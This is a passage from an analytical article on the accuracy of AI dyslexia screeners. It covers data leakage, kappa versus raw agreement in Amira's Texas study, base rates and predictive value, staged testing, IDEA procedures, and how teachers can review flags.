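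One of the 99 percent results is for a model that distinguished rereading a line from skipping one, not one that identified dyslexia. Four of the 14 models used recordings of the same 185 children in Sweden, so their accuracies of roughly 96 percent are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

A more serious problem is data leakage, which happens when information about the test cases gets into the training data. One Serbian team had 378 eye-movement recordings from 30 children, each of whom read a series of texts. If researchers randomly set aside a fifth of such recordings for testing, nearly every child will have recordings in both the training and test sets. The model can then learn to match a particular child's eye movements to that child's diagnosis, and score well without learning anything general about dyslexia.

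The Serbian team prevented this by training on 29 children, testing on the one left out, and repeating the process until every child had been tested. Its best model was 94 percent accurate. Other researchers were less careful or did not explain what they did.

A Turkish study that used electrodes to pick up eye movements reported an accuracy of 99.97 percent for 36 children. A single mistake among 36 children would lower accuracy to 97.2 percent, so the figure must be based on pieces of recordings instead of children. Leakage is most likely when accuracy is calculated this way. Dutta and colleagues rate the result as being at high risk of inflation.

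### Trying a tool somewhere new

A tool can also fail at a new site because the children, equipment or teaching differ. Materazzini and colleagues cite a classifier that used brain scans to identify students with dyslexia. It was 80 percent accurate for the 49 students in the original sample, but 59 percent accurate for 876 people from the general population, with many false alarms.

The drop is sometimes smaller. Dutta and colleagues describe a Czech eye-tracking model that was 86.7 percent accurate for 35 pupils and 86.1 percent on a separate set of data. That is encouraging, though the original sample had only 13 children with dyslexia. Few of the other eye-tracking teams tested their models on outside data. Ahmed also asks for more tests of this kind, so the shortage extends beyond eye tracking.

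### What counts as the right answer

Many of these studies had no diagnoses to compare their flags with. The researchers who recorded the 185 Swedish children sorted them into high and low risk by their reading test scores. A Finnish team classified 161 students by a cutoff on a reading fluency test, and its model then found about 85 percent of the weak readers from their eye movements.

Predicting a fluency score from eye movements is easier than predicting dyslexia, because the model would have to distinguish dyslexia from other causes of slow reading. Amira's overall reading score and its reference standard, MAP Growth, don't make that distinction either. If a girl reads poorly because she missed a year of school, both tests will probably give her a low score, and her flag will count as correct in the study.

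A professional diagnosis is a better reference standard, but it is still imperfect. Rello and colleagues acknowledge that many people with dyslexia are never diagnosed, and that nobody knows how accurate the diagnoses in their study were. If some children in a comparison group have undiagnosed dyslexia and the tool flags them, the study counts those flags as false alarms, which makes the tool look worse than it is. Errors in the reference standard can also make a tool look better than it is.

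### Amira's study in Texas

Companies that sell speech-based screeners often publish another kind of accuracy figure, the share of words on which the software and a human scorer agree. Amira Learning's *Delivering Equity* (2026) describes a study from that spring in seven schools in a Texas district. Human scorers used a standard set of rules to mark 1,827 passage readings by children from kindergarten to fifth grade. The company compared their marks with the software's and found that they agreed on 96.9 percent of 301,858 words.

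The company's psychometrics team ran the study with the district, and its chief AI scientist reviewed the results, but the company presents the study as independent validation.

Agreement of 96.9 percent is less impressive than it looks, for the same reason that accuracy misleads when few children have dyslexia. Children read most words correctly, so two scorers would agree on most words even if they handed out their marks at random. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

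$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement. The agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, is how often the scorers would agree if each marked the same share of words correct as they actually did but picked those words at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

The average kappa in Texas was 0.698. Amira Learning notes that researchers regard anything above 0.6 as substantial agreement. But kappa can also be used to work out roughly how many words the children misread, which the company's summary of the study leaves out. Putting 0.969 and 0.698 into the formula gives an expected agreement of about 0.897. If the software and the human scorers marked about the same share of words correct, and $q$ is that share, then

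$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 \approx 0.897$$

and $q$ is about 0.946. So the human scorers marked roughly 94 to 95 percent of the words correct. A program that ignored the recordings and marked every word correct would have agreed with them on 94 to 95 percent of words. The estimate is approximate because the published kappa is an average, and an average kappa need not match the pooled figure for all words.

The average reading was 165 words long. On these assumptions, a human scorer would mark about nine words wrong. The program that marks everything correct would miss all nine. Amira would catch about six, miss two or three, and mark two or three correctly read words as wrong. It clearly detects real errors, but only around 70 percent of those that a person hears.

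Whether 70 percent is good depends on how often two trained people agree about the same recordings, since some mumbled words are hard for anyone to judge. The company says its result is in line with published research, but the 96 to 97 percent range it cites measures agreement between people and Amira's scoring, not between two people.

### From words to risk levels

None of this shows how accurate a child's risk level is, partly because the disagreements were not spread evenly. In half of the readings, the software and the human scorer agreed on more than 98 percent of words, so a minority of readings must have lowered the overall figure. A few disputed words make little difference for most children, but the score of a child in that minority could be quite inaccurate.

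In one case, the child was talking about something other than the passage, and in another, the microphone was badly placed in a noisy room. Amira Learning argues that the model was not at fault in either case. That may be true, but the child still gets a score, and if nobody listens to the recording, the score can lead to a flag. In giving its figure of 96 to 97 percent, the company assumes that teachers review the recordings the software marks as poor.

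A second statistic, which seems more relevant to risk, is the correlation between Amira's and human scorers' counts of words correct per minute. It was 0.995 in separate test data. That is very high, but even the program that marks every word correct would probably do well on this measure, because children differ much more in how fast they read than in how many words they misread. Constant errors also don't affect correlation. If the software took five words per minute off every child's score, the correlation would stay the same, but more children would fall below the cut score.

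The Texas study covered only passage reading. Screeners for kindergarten and first grade rely heavily on other tasks, which may be harder for software to score. *Evaluation of the Consistency of a Speech Verification System with Human Raters* (Petscher, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) compared human scorers with software from another company, SoapBox Labs. Agreement was lower when children blended separate sounds into words than when they read words or named things. It also varied from item to item within a task. University researchers led this study, providing the kind of outside check that Amira's figures lack. Like the Texas study, though, it tested how answers were scored, not how accurate the flags were.

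To measure the accuracy of the flags, researchers would have to screen a group of children, fully evaluate both the flagged and unflagged ones, and compare the results. Amira Learning offers a weaker argument. It says its tool flags 15 to 17 percent of children, which matches the International Dyslexia Association's estimate of how common dyslexia is, but a tool that flagged 16 percent of children at random would match the estimate equally well.

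State agencies provide some outside scrutiny. In January 2026 the Buros Center for Testing, at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln, reviewed 11 screeners from seven companies for Nebraska's education department. According to Amira Learning, which competes with the other companies, the reviewers listed classification accuracy as a weakness of DIBELS, a widely used set of short reading tests, and wanted more evidence for MAP Reading Fluency. Amira came first in a Georgia review in 2024 and an Oklahoma review in 2025.

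These reviews are useful for comparing products, and they push companies to publish figures they might otherwise withhold. But reviewers work largely from the evidence that companies submit, so they can notice a missing analysis or a sample that is too small, but would need new data to discover that a screener performs worse in schools the company never studied.

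## How much weight should one flag carry?

How far to trust a flag depends on the base rate as well as on the tool's sensitivity and specificity.

Suppose a district screens 1,000 children, 100 of whom have dyslexia, a base rate of 10 percent. Its tool has 80 percent sensitivity and 80 percent specificity, close to the published figures for the Spanish computer game.

| | Dyslexia | No dyslexia | Total |
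|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 80 | 180 | 260 |
| **Not flagged** | 20 | 720 | 740 |
| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Only 80 of the 260 flagged children have dyslexia, a positive predictive value of 31 percent. The other 180 were flagged wrongly, even though the tool classifies 80 percent of all children correctly. This happens because 900 of the 1,000 children don't have dyslexia, so wrongly flagging a fifth of them produces more flags than correctly flagging four-fifths of the 100 who do. A negative result is more reliable. Of the 740 children the tool doesn't flag, 97 percent don't have dyslexia, though that was already true of 90 percent of the whole group.

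For a base rate $p$, the formula is

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)}$$

With the numbers above, the probability that a flagged child has dyslexia is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or 0.31. This is three times the probability before the flag, but still well below 0.5.

### Adding what the school already knows

The base rate is the right starting point for a child about whom the school knows nothing else. If it does know something, a likelihood ratio shows how far the flag should move the estimate. This ratio compares how often a result occurs in children with the condition and in children without it:

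$$LR_{\text{flag}} = \frac{\text{sensitivity}}{1 - \text{specificity}} = \frac{0.80}{0.20} = 4 \qquad LR_{\text{no flag}} = \frac{1 - \text{sensitivity}}{\text{specificity}} = \frac{0.20}{0.80} = 0.25$$

Likelihood ratios multiply odds, not percentages. A 10 percent chance is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by a likelihood ratio of 4 gives 4 to 9, or 4 chances in 13, which is the same 31 percent as before.

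A girl with a 40 percent chance of dyslexia before the screening (her prior probability) has odds of 2 to 3. The same flag from the same tool raises her odds to 8 to 3, a probability of about 73 percent, so she is much more likely than not to have dyslexia.

A prior of 40 percent is realistic for some children. In the Dutch study *The Effect of Parents’ Literacy Skills and Children’s Preliteracy Skills*, 50 of 132 children at family risk (38 percent) had dyslexia at age nine, against 6 of 70 children at low risk (9 percent). The family histories in that study were unusually solid, because each child at risk had at least one parent and one close relative with dyslexia, and the researchers confirmed the parents' dyslexia with reading tests. A parent's tick next to "reading problems in the family" on a school form is weaker evidence. A child with only that tick would probably need further evidence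 to reach 40 percent, such as the concern of a teacher who has watched her read for months.

If the tool doesn't flag the girl, her chance falls from 40 to 14 percent. That is still higher than the 10 percent chance for a child picked at random, so the school would have reason to keep watching her.

Other information can lower the estimate. The review *Reading disorders and dyslexia* describes a Finnish study in which a family history raised the probability of a reading disability, but early skill at naming letters reduced it considerably.

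### Counting the same evidence twice

The calculation for the girl probably gives the flag a little too much weight, because it assumes that a flag is as informative for children with a family history as for everyone else. According to *Oral Language Deficits in Familial Dyslexia*, children at family risk who become normal readers still do less well than children without that risk, so a tool is likely to flag more of them by mistake. If its specificity among them were 70 percent instead of 80, the girl's chance after a flag would be 64 percent, not 73.

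A teacher's concern can overlap with the flag even more. If she is worried because the girl stumbles over letter sounds, and the tool tests letter sounds, her concern and the flag partly reflect the same difficulty. If she became worried after reading last term's screening report, her concern may add no new evidence.

Thompson, Hulme and colleagues (2015), in *Developmental dyslexia*, followed British children from age three and a half to eight to see how much family history adds to direct tests. Many of the children had a family history of dyslexia or early language problems. Of the 219 they could classify at eight, 47 had dyslexia. Up to age five and a half, a family history multiplied the odds of dyslexia by roughly 3.5 to 4, even after they accounted for the reading-related skills that predicted dyslexia at each age.

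By age six or seven, family history was no longer a statistically significant predictor once letter knowledge, awareness of sounds and rapid naming were taken into account, presumably because the tests captured much of the same information. But family history was still associated with an estimated 2.4-fold increase in the odds, and the margin of error only just included no effect. It may therefore still be useful after first grade, though schools should give it less weight when they already have good test results.

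### Stricter flags and later flags

A flag also carries more weight when the tool's threshold is stricter. Thompson and colleagues built a model that estimates each child's risk at ages six to seven, and they reported its accuracy at three thresholds. The last two columns below follow from their figures and the 10 percent base rate used above.

| Estimated risk that triggers a flag | Sensitivity | Specificity | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Chance of dyslexia after a flag |
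|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 89.4% | 76.4% | 3.8 | 30% |
| 25% | 76.6% | 86.3% | 5.6 | 38% |
| 50% | 63.8% | 94.0% | 10.6 | 54% |

These figures are probably optimistic, because the team seems to have built and tested the model on the same children, but the pattern should still hold. Only children who get the strictest flag are more likely than not to have dyslexia, and that flag misses more than a third of the children who have it. A child far beyond a cut score is therefore more likely to have dyslexia than one who just crossed it, and a report that shows only "at risk" doesn't show that difference.

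Flags on very young children carry little weight. At age three and a half, a threshold that caught 90 percent of the children who later had dyslexia cleared only 43 percent of the others. With a base rate of 10 percent, such a flag would raise a child's chance of dyslexia to about 15 percent.

Screening may be more accurate after even a few months of teaching. The Danish study *Early Identification of Reading Difficulties* compared screening before formal reading lessons with screening six months into the first year. In their review, Bakhti and colleagues list its specificity as 29 percent for the early screening and 7 percent for the late one, both at 80 percent sensitivity. These are probably false alarm rates, because a specificity of 7 percent would make the late screening worse than flagging children at random. The specificities would then be 71 and 93 percent, and waiting would raise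 the chance that a flagged child has a true difficulty from 23 to 56 percent, again at a base rate of 10 percent.

### The same tool in a different school

*Prevalence of undiagnosed dyslexia in African-American primary school children* (Cassidy, Reggio and colleagues, 2023) reports on two New Orleans charter schools where most children came from low-income families. Teachers filled in a questionnaire about 246 children in kindergarten to second grade, and it flagged 121 of them. The researchers tested the 92 flagged children whose parents agreed and judged that 57 of them, or 62 percent, had a profile consistent with dyslexia. That is twice the 31 percent in the worked example. A tool with 80 percent sensitivity and specificity would produce equally reliable flags if about 29 percent of the children had dyslexia.

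Part of the difference may come from the definition. The researchers counted reading scores below 90 as low, and about a quarter of American children score that low on a typical test of this kind. They required every reading measure to be low, but this doesn't separate dyslexia from the effects of weak teaching. Another 21 children had unclear results. One of the researchers, Sally Shaywitz, developed the questionnaire. Because the team tested only flagged children, the study can't show how many children the questionnaire missed.

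A higher base rate makes flags more reliable and all-clears less reliable. Klingbeil, Latham and colleagues (2022), in *Toward an Evidence-Based Assessment Approach to Academic Screening in Schools*, examined how many children failed to reach proficiency on state tests in Wisconsin, Florida and Oregon. They wanted a flagged child to have at least a 50 percent chance of failing, and an unflagged child no more than a 10 percent chance. A single test with a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 70 percent meets both conditions only where between 25 and 45 percent of children fail.

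Only 26 percent of the calculated base rates, one for each grade in each district and year, were in that range. Nearly 72 percent were higher. The average in Wisconsin was 54 percent. At that rate, a child not flagged by the tool in the worked example would still have a 23 percent chance of failing. Base rates also moved a good deal from year to year, so a district can't assume that a flag means the same thing this year as it did last year.

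VanDerHeyden (2013), in *Universal screening may not be for everyone*, argues that schools should use these probabilities to decide whether to test at all, because it is sometimes better to start teaching straight away. If more than half of a grade is likely to fail, improving lessons for everyone makes more sense than identifying individual students. Dyslexia is much rarer, so an all-clear is usually fairly safe, but a flag is weak evidence of it.

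### Testing the flagged children again

The obvious remedy for weak flags is to give the flagged children a second, more specific test. Suppose a reading specialist gives the 260 flagged children a test with a sensitivity of 85 percent and a specificity of 90 percent. Of the 80 who have dyslexia, 68 would test positive, as would 18 of the 180 who don't. Of those 86 children, 79 percent would have dyslexia.

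But the second test also drops 12 children with dyslexia whom the tool had found. It can't find the 20 whom the tool missed, because they never take it. Together, the two stages miss 32 of the original 100 children with dyslexia.

The calculation also assumes that the tests make unrelated mistakes, which may not be true. If the software scored a boy wrongly because of his accent, another speech-based test may do the same, and a child who can't sit still for one test may not sit still for the next. If the second test also flags half of the 180 false alarms, 158 children remain and only 43 percent of them have dyslexia. A second test is more useful if it differs from the first, for example if a person gives it on another day and includes spelling.

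| Design | Second tests given | Children still flagged | Share with dyslexia | Missed, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 0 | 260 | 31% | 20 |
| Two tests, unrelated mistakes | 260 | 86 | 79% | 32 |
| Two tests, half of the false alarms persist | 260 | 158 | 43% | 32 |
| More sensitive first test, then the second test, unrelated mistakes | 360 | 104 | 74% | 23 |

The design in the last row uses a first test with 90 percent sensitivity and 70 percent specificity. It finds about nine more children with dyslexia than the other two-stage design with unrelated mistakes, but requires 100 more second tests.

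Researchers who design staged screening tend to let one poor result send a child to the next stage. *Validity and feasibility of a predictive language screening tool in 2-year-old children*, which concerns delayed speech and not dyslexia, set its opening questionnaire for parents to catch 90 percent of cases, and pediatricians then tested only the children who failed it. In the Italian study *The Submerged Dyslexia Iceberg*, a child went on to the next stage after a poor result on either a teacher questionnaire or a dictation test. That rule caught 12 of the 13 children who already had a diagnosis, and the one it missed had just finished a course of treatment. Thirteen children are too few to establish how many undiagnosed children the rule missed.

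Staging can also save time by exempting children who plainly don't need more tests. The Danish kindergarten test in *Predicting response to early reading intervention for children at risk for dyslexia* (2026) starts with a list of words. A child who reads even one correctly is generally not considered at risk, and the examiner continues only if in doubt. *Developing a Multi-Dimensional Early Elementary Mathematics Screener and Diagnostic Tool* argues for staging in mathematics, where a short first test has too few questions to avoid false alarms.

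Direct evidence that staged screening works better in schools is limited. The National Center on Improving Literacy's *Direct vs. Multigate* (2023) summarizes a study of older elementary pupils in which a second measure improved accuracy but took more time and staff. It also says this reduces the chance of overlooking children who need help. A second test given only to flagged children can't do that unless the school also makes the first test more sensitive. Bakhti and colleagues recommend a sensitive first screen followed by more specific tests, but they call this a pragmatic choice. Only three of the 16 studies they reviewed used stages, and they couldn't determine whether one tool, several at once or several in sequence worked best.

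Extra teaching can also serve as a second stage, as it does in Tennessee. A child's progress in the lessons repeats less of the information in the flag than another short test would, but this evidence takes weeks or months to collect, and a child without dyslexia may make no progress if the teaching is poor.

### When is the chance high enough to act?

Whether 31 percent is enough depends on what the school means to do. Call the child's chance of having the condition $p$. Let $B$ be the benefit of acting if she has it, and $H$ the harm of acting if she doesn't. Acting does more good than harm on average when

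$$pB > (1-p)H, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{H}{H+B}$$

The fraction on the right is the action threshold. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* gives a medical example. Missing a disease has a harm of 95 and treating it has a harm of 15, so finding it has a benefit of 80. An unneeded intervention has a harm of 5. The threshold is therefore 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6 percent, which means doctors should act on even a small risk.

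In the worked example, 260 children are flagged, of whom 80 have dyslexia and 180 do not. Giving them all extra reading lessons is worthwhile if the benefit to a child with dyslexia is more than 2.25 times (180/80) the harm to a child without it. That seems a modest requirement, since children miss only some ordinary class time for a few weeks, and many of the 180 read poorly for other reasons and may benefit too. If the benefit is four times the harm, lessons are worthwhile for any child whose chance of having dyslexia is above 20 percent, and a flagged child's chance is about 31 percent.

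Labeling a child requires a higher probability. If a wrong label does three times as much harm at this stage as a correct one does good, the probability of a disability must reach 75 percent to justify a label. Even the girl with a prior of 40 percent falls just short of that after a flag. US law in any case forbids schools to decide eligibility for special education on a single measure. The threshold for referral to a full evaluation is somewhere in between, because an evaluation uses scarce time but leaves the decision open.

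The numbers for benefit and harm are judgments, and the benefit is harder to defend. It depends on whether the lessons work, and the poor results in the 2015 federal evaluation of reading interventions are a reason for caution. If the lessons do no good, $B$ is zero and even an accurate flag doesn't justify them. The benefit also depends on what would happen without the flag. In a school that screens again in January, acting on a flag in September gains a child only four months of help.

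### What the mistakes cost

When screening misses a child, the main harm is delayed help. According to *Determinants to implementing a new early literacy screener* (2025), intensive teaching can reduce or eliminate reading difficulties if children get it in their first two years of school. Petscher and colleagues add that interventions from third grade onward take longer and are less likely to succeed. An all-clear can also do harm if it persuades a teacher or parent to stop worrying.

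Missing a child's dyslexia can also cause emotional harm. Cassidy and colleagues write that children with undiagnosed dyslexia come to think of themselves as "dumb", that some would rather misbehave than read aloud in class, and that a diagnosis often comes as a relief. They offer this as experience and did not measure it in their study, but it suggests that a correct label may do more than stigmatize, because it may replace a worse one that the child has already given herself.

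That argument doesn't help a child who gets the label by mistake. Her teachers may expect less of her, and her parents may worry or pay for private tests. Petscher and colleagues list anxiety and unneeded treatment among the known drawbacks of medical screening. It is much less clear how often a mistaken reading flag causes either, and the answer probably depends on how the school words the letter home.

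Wasted specialist time is easier to estimate. If a full evaluation takes eight hours, evaluating all 260 flagged children takes 2,080 hours, or a year of 40-hour weeks for one psychologist with no holidays. The 180 children without dyslexia account for 1,440 of those hours. A correctly flagged child with dyslexia could wait nearly a year to be evaluated.

### Sensitive screens or small groups?

Many developers of screeners would accept more false alarms to miss fewer children. The manual for Multitudes, a reading screener for the early grades, puts sensitivity ahead of specificity so that children get help before their reading problems become entrenched. Bakhti and colleagues cite a recommended sensitivity of 90 percent, on the assumption that later tests will identify the false alarms.

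The objection is that extra teaching works because the groups are small. The RTI Network's *Screening for Reading Problems in an RTI Framework*, which concerns schools that increase help depending on how children respond, refers to research on teaching children alone or in threes. It warns that too many false alarms could force schools to use much larger groups. In the worked example, 260 children need 87 groups of three. A district with staff for 30 groups would have to put eight or nine children in each. On this view, low specificity harms the children whom high sensitivity is supposed to protect, because the 80 who have dyslexia get weaker lessons when the groups must also include the 180 who don't.

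Reading Rockets, a website about teaching children to read, answers that wrongly flagged children will soon test out of the extra lessons if the school monitors their progress. That is a good answer where monitoring happens and places open up quickly. But the groups are still overfull in the first weeks, and the monitoring takes staff time. A child who tests out may have needed the lessons and benefited from them, so a quick exit doesn't prove the flag was wrong.

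Those worried about overload can reply that schools should wait to screen until the tests are more accurate. Petscher and colleagues note that many kindergarten screeners produce very high rates of false alarms early in the year, because so many children score near the bottom. The guidance for Multitudes is to wait until kindergartners have had at least eight weeks of teaching, and first and second graders four to six weeks. A delay of a few weeks seems easy to accept. Reading Rockets says predictions improve by the end of first grade, because children can then be tested on actual words, but waiting that long would use up much of the period in which help does the most good.

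Much of this dispute is about capacity. A district with enough reading teachers can act on a sensitive screen and use children's progress in the lessons to identify false alarms. A district with too few places has a stronger case for a second test. At 15 minutes per child, retesting the 260 flagged children takes 65 hours. If the two tests make unrelated mistakes, the district needs 29 groups of three instead of 87, within the 30 it can run. If half of the false alarms persist, it needs 53, which is still too many. Either way, the second test wrongly clears 12 children with dyslexia, who lose their places. If the mistakes are unrelated, the 174 children it clears have about a 7 percent chance of dyslexia, more than double that of children the tool never flagged, so the school should recheck them first.

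## What should people do between a flag and a decision?

A school has nine steps to take between a flag and a decision about disability. Most flagged children never reach the last step, because the flag turns out to be wrong or extra teaching solves the problem. The table lists the steps in their usual order in an American school.

| Step | Who acts | What they see | What they can overrule | What they record |
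|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the test session | Teacher or test supervisor | Test status, sound warnings, notes on the session | The result, by ordering a retest | What went wrong and why the child is retesting |
| 2. Review the scoring | Teacher | Transcript and recording | The software's marking of single words | Old and new scores, and who changed them |
| 3. Compare with other evidence | Teacher, with parents and a reading specialist | Classwork, earlier scores, attendance, family history | The flag or the all-clear, as a guide to teaching | Whether the evidence agrees |
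| 4. Start extra teaching | Teacher or reading specialist | Scores for each skill | The software's suggested groups and lessons | Start date, content, attendance |
| 5. Monitor progress | Whoever teaches the group | Repeated short tests | The teaching plan | Scores and changes of plan |
| 6. Refer | Teacher, other staff or a parent | All the records so far | An all-clear, if the child is struggling | Date, reasons, the school's reply |
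| 7. Obtain consent | Parent | Written notice of the proposed evaluation | The school's proposal, by refusing | Signed consent and its date |
| 8. Evaluate | School psychologist and other qualified staff | Several tests, a classroom observation, the child's history | The screening result, if better evidence contradicts it | A written report |
| 9. Decide | A team that includes the parents | The full evaluation | Any single score | The decision, the reasons and any dissent |

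The steps can overlap, and a parent can ask for an evaluation at any point. Good records matter because the people who make the decision were rarely there when the software flagged the student. A psychologist who learns in March that software flagged a boy in September can't tell whether his microphone was working unless someone wrote it down.

### Checking the test session

According to Amira Learning's *Amira ISIP Assess & Amira Evaluar User Manual* (2026), results reach the teacher's dashboard within minutes and without human intervention. A risk label therefore normally appears before anyone has listened to the child. Teachers can override the scoring, which the company calls a "crucial safety net", but they have to go back to a result that already looks finished.

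The checking starts during the test. A supervisor walks around the room and afterwards fills in a form, recording the times and attendance and ticking boxes for any technical faults, noise or problems such as illness. The form covers the whole session, so a supervisor who ticks the box for sound problems should also name the children affected. Otherwise the record is little help in judging any one child's result.

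The teacher then looks at each child's status. "Manual Review" means she should listen to the recording. "Reassess" means a fault made the score invalid. If the district scheduled the test, the software gives it again at the child's next login. Otherwise, the teacher has to assign it herself, and if she misses the status, the child will have no valid result for that round.

Amira also marks recordings with poor sound. In its paper on fairness, Amira Learning calls these marks yellow flags and recommends that teachers review the sessions and consider a retest. According to the manual, "suspicious audio" alerts appear in a report for administrators, which a company representative has to configure. A district should make sure that someone passes these warnings on to teachers.

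A wrong grade on the class list or a shared login can make a score inaccurate even when the recording is clear, because the software uses a child's grade to score her reading and adapts to the voice recorded under each login. A teacher can check both in seconds.

The manual's rules on retesting conflict. One part lets a teacher retest a child after an alarm or a classroom distraction. Another part, on test security, says that disruptions and illness do not justify a retest. It allows one only if someone gave the child meaningful help, she didn't get the accommodations she needed, or someone else took the test under her login. The stricter rule may be meant to stop schools from retesting children until they get the scores they want. Taken literally, though, it would leave a six-year-old with a risk level based on a test that a fire alarm interrupted.

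A district should set its rule for retesting before testing starts and apply it to good results as well as bad ones. If teachers retest only the children whose flags surprise them, they will remove some false alarms but miss any child who passed because a neighbor whispered the answers. Amira Learning puts the national retest rate below 1 percent, which means either that sessions nearly always go well or that teachers seldom check them.

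A teacher can also repeat a single skill test, which takes three to seven minutes. The new score appears in a separate report and doesn't replace the original. If noise spoiled a girl's blending task and she does well on the repeat, her original risk level still stands. Unless the teacher orders a full retest or adds a note to her file, next year's teacher will see only the flag.

### Reviewing the scoring

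If the session was sound, the teacher can check whether the software scored the child's reading correctly. She can correct mistakes herself only if her district's administrator lets teachers mark errors, skipped words and self-corrections in a passage. That setting applies only to passages, so a teacher who disputes a blending score, or the risk level itself, would probably have to order a retest.

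Amira Learning tells supervisors to leave the scoring to the software and not to worry about unclear answers. This is good advice during the test, because an adult who stepped in would distort the result. After the test, however, the unclear answers are the most useful ones to listen to.

Re-marking can also introduce bias, because a teacher who is fond of a child may mishear an error as the correct word. If she marks more generously than the software does, her pupils will get fewer flags than equally weak readers in another class. A sensible rule is to correct only clear mistakes, keep the original score and record who made the change.

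### Comparing the flag with the child's work

A teacher has evidence that the software lacks, such as how a child spells in her own writing, how she copes with an unfamiliar book and how many weeks of school she has missed. If this evidence supports the flag, the school can start extra teaching without much debate, but if it contradicts the flag, a short check is worth the time.

Suppose the software flags a boy who reads his classroom books fluently. His teacher could spend five minutes asking him to read some words he hasn't seen before. If he reads them easily, the test session probably went badly. If he can't, he may have memorized the books, and the software has detected something the teacher missed.

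An all-clear should be treated the same way as a flag if the teacher or a parent is worried. In the worked example of 1,000 children, the tool cleared 20 who had dyslexia. Their teachers and parents are the most likely to notice the mistake.

### From extra teaching to an evaluation

After a flag, the school can start extra teaching. The software may suggest groups and lessons for it, which teachers are free to ignore. Amira Learning recommends a short test every week for children who get intensive help and every two weeks for those with moderate difficulties. It advises teachers to look for a trend over four to eight weeks, because a single score means little. If the trend is flat, teachers should first question the teaching, and only then treat the trend as evidence of a lasting difficulty.

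The Individuals with Disabilities Education Act (IDEA), the main US special-education law, sets the rules for what happens after a flag. It distinguishes screening from evaluation by purpose. A teacher or specialist may screen a pupil to decide how to teach her, and this doesn't count as an evaluation for special education. A school also doesn't need a parent's consent for a test it gives to every child, unless it asks all parents for consent. But staff must get a parent's informed written consent before testing a child to find out whether she has a disability.

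The line between screening and evaluation is hard to draw for follow-up tests. A reading specialist who tests how well a flagged student blends sounds is screening if she uses the result to choose the student's next lessons, but evaluating if she is gathering evidence of a disability. A school that keeps adding follow-up tests may end up evaluating the student without her parents' consent and without the deadline that comes with consent, which is normally 60 days unless the state sets its own.

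Parents keep a good deal of control. If they refuse an evaluation, the school may be able to challenge the refusal through mediation or a hearing, but it doesn't have to. Consent to an evaluation is not consent to special education, and if parents refuse the services, the school can't use a hearing to overrule them. A school that turns down a parent's request for an evaluation must explain why in writing.

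IDEA bars a school from using any single measure as the sole criterion for deciding whether a child has a disability, so even a perfectly accurate flag could not settle the question. A team that suspects a learning disability must include the child's regular teacher and someone qualified to test children individually, and it must consider an observation of the child in class. Each member states in writing whether they agree with the conclusion.

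The team cannot find a child eligible if the main reason for her difficulty is a lack of suitable teaching, so the school should record what it taught in the extra lessons, how often she attended and how her scores changed. Without those records, the team can't easily tell a child who didn't respond to good teaching from one who barely received it.

These protections cover the decision about disability, but the software has more influence before that decision. IDEA does not require anyone to review a flag before a school uses it to assign children to a reading group, and a child whom the tool wrongly clears may never come to anyone's attention.

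### What can a teacher with 25 pupils review?

Amira's standard first-grade test lasts 20 to 25 minutes, so a teacher would need eight to ten hours to listen to 25 full sessions. Giving each child a ten-minute test in person would take about half as long. No teacher could listen to every session three times a year, and the software would save no time if one did.

Listening only to the reading passages is more manageable. Each passage lasts 90 seconds to four minutes, so 25 take about 40 to 100 minutes. If the tool flags 15 to 17 percent of children, as Amira Learning reports, about four of the 25 children will be flagged, and listening to their passages will take 6 to 16 minutes.

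The teacher also needs time to look at classwork and earlier scores. If this takes ten minutes per child, the whole review takes just under an hour for four flagged pupils, or about an hour and a half if she adds three unflagged pupils who worry her. That is realistic three times a year if the school sets the time aside. But in a class with 12 flags, the flagged children alone would take well over two hours.

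### Ways to divide the work

Schools and developers can combine the tool with human judgment in several ways. The numbers below are based on the worked example, in which 10 percent of children have dyslexia and the tool flags 26 percent, or six or seven children in a class of 25.

| Design | What the person does in a class of 25 | Can the person catch false alarms? | Can the person catch missed children? |
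|---|---|---|---|
| Review every result | Looks at all 25 | Yes | Yes |
| Review only flags | Looks at six or seven | Yes | No |
| Judge before seeing the flag | Rates all 25 briefly, then looks into disagreements | Yes | Yes, if already worried about the child |
| Tool abstains when unsure | Looks at the children without a clear result | Only among those children | Only among those children |

Reviewing every result can find children the tool missed, but most of the effort goes into children who are doing well. In the example, a teacher would have to review 37 all-clears on average to find one child with dyslexia. Reviewing only flags takes much less work, but it can't find a child the tool missed, however careful the review.

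In the third design, the teacher rates each pupil's reading before she opens the report. At half a minute per child, this takes less than 15 minutes. The flag can't have influenced her ratings, so they are separate evidence, and they bring in children who worry her but have no flag. Whether judging first also reduces over-reliance is a separate question. Some developers choose the opposite order. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, for example, evaluates ADIS, an autism system that supports clinicians before they decide.

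In most classrooms, it is probably best for the teacher to rate every child quickly, then look more closely at the children who were flagged and those whose rating disagrees with the screening result. This fits the time a teacher has and gives children the screener missed a second chance to be identified. However, this recommendation is based on arithmetic, not on trials that compared these designs in reading screening.

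### A tool that abstains: Canvas Dx for autism

Developers can also let a tool withhold its result. Amira does this when a recording is unusable. Canvas Dx, a device that helps clinicians diagnose autism in children aged 18 to 72 months, does it when the information about a child is inconclusive.

A caregiver spends about five minutes on a questionnaire and uploads two short home videos, which trained analysts score. A clinician answers questions for about ten minutes and needs no specialist training to do so, according to *Integration of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Autism Diagnostic Device*. An algorithm combines the answers and returns a positive, negative or indeterminate result.

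*Evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based medical device for diagnosis of autism* (Megerian, Dey and colleagues, 2022) compared the device's results with specialists' diagnoses of children with suspected developmental delays. Only 425 of the 711 children enrolled completed the study, partly because the pandemic closed many sites. Some of the researchers worked for Cognoa, which developed the device.

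| Result from Canvas Dx | Autism | No autism | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 63 | 15 | 78 |
| Negative | 1 | 56 | 57 |
| Indeterminate | 58 | 232 | 290 |
| **Total** | **122** | **303** | **425** |

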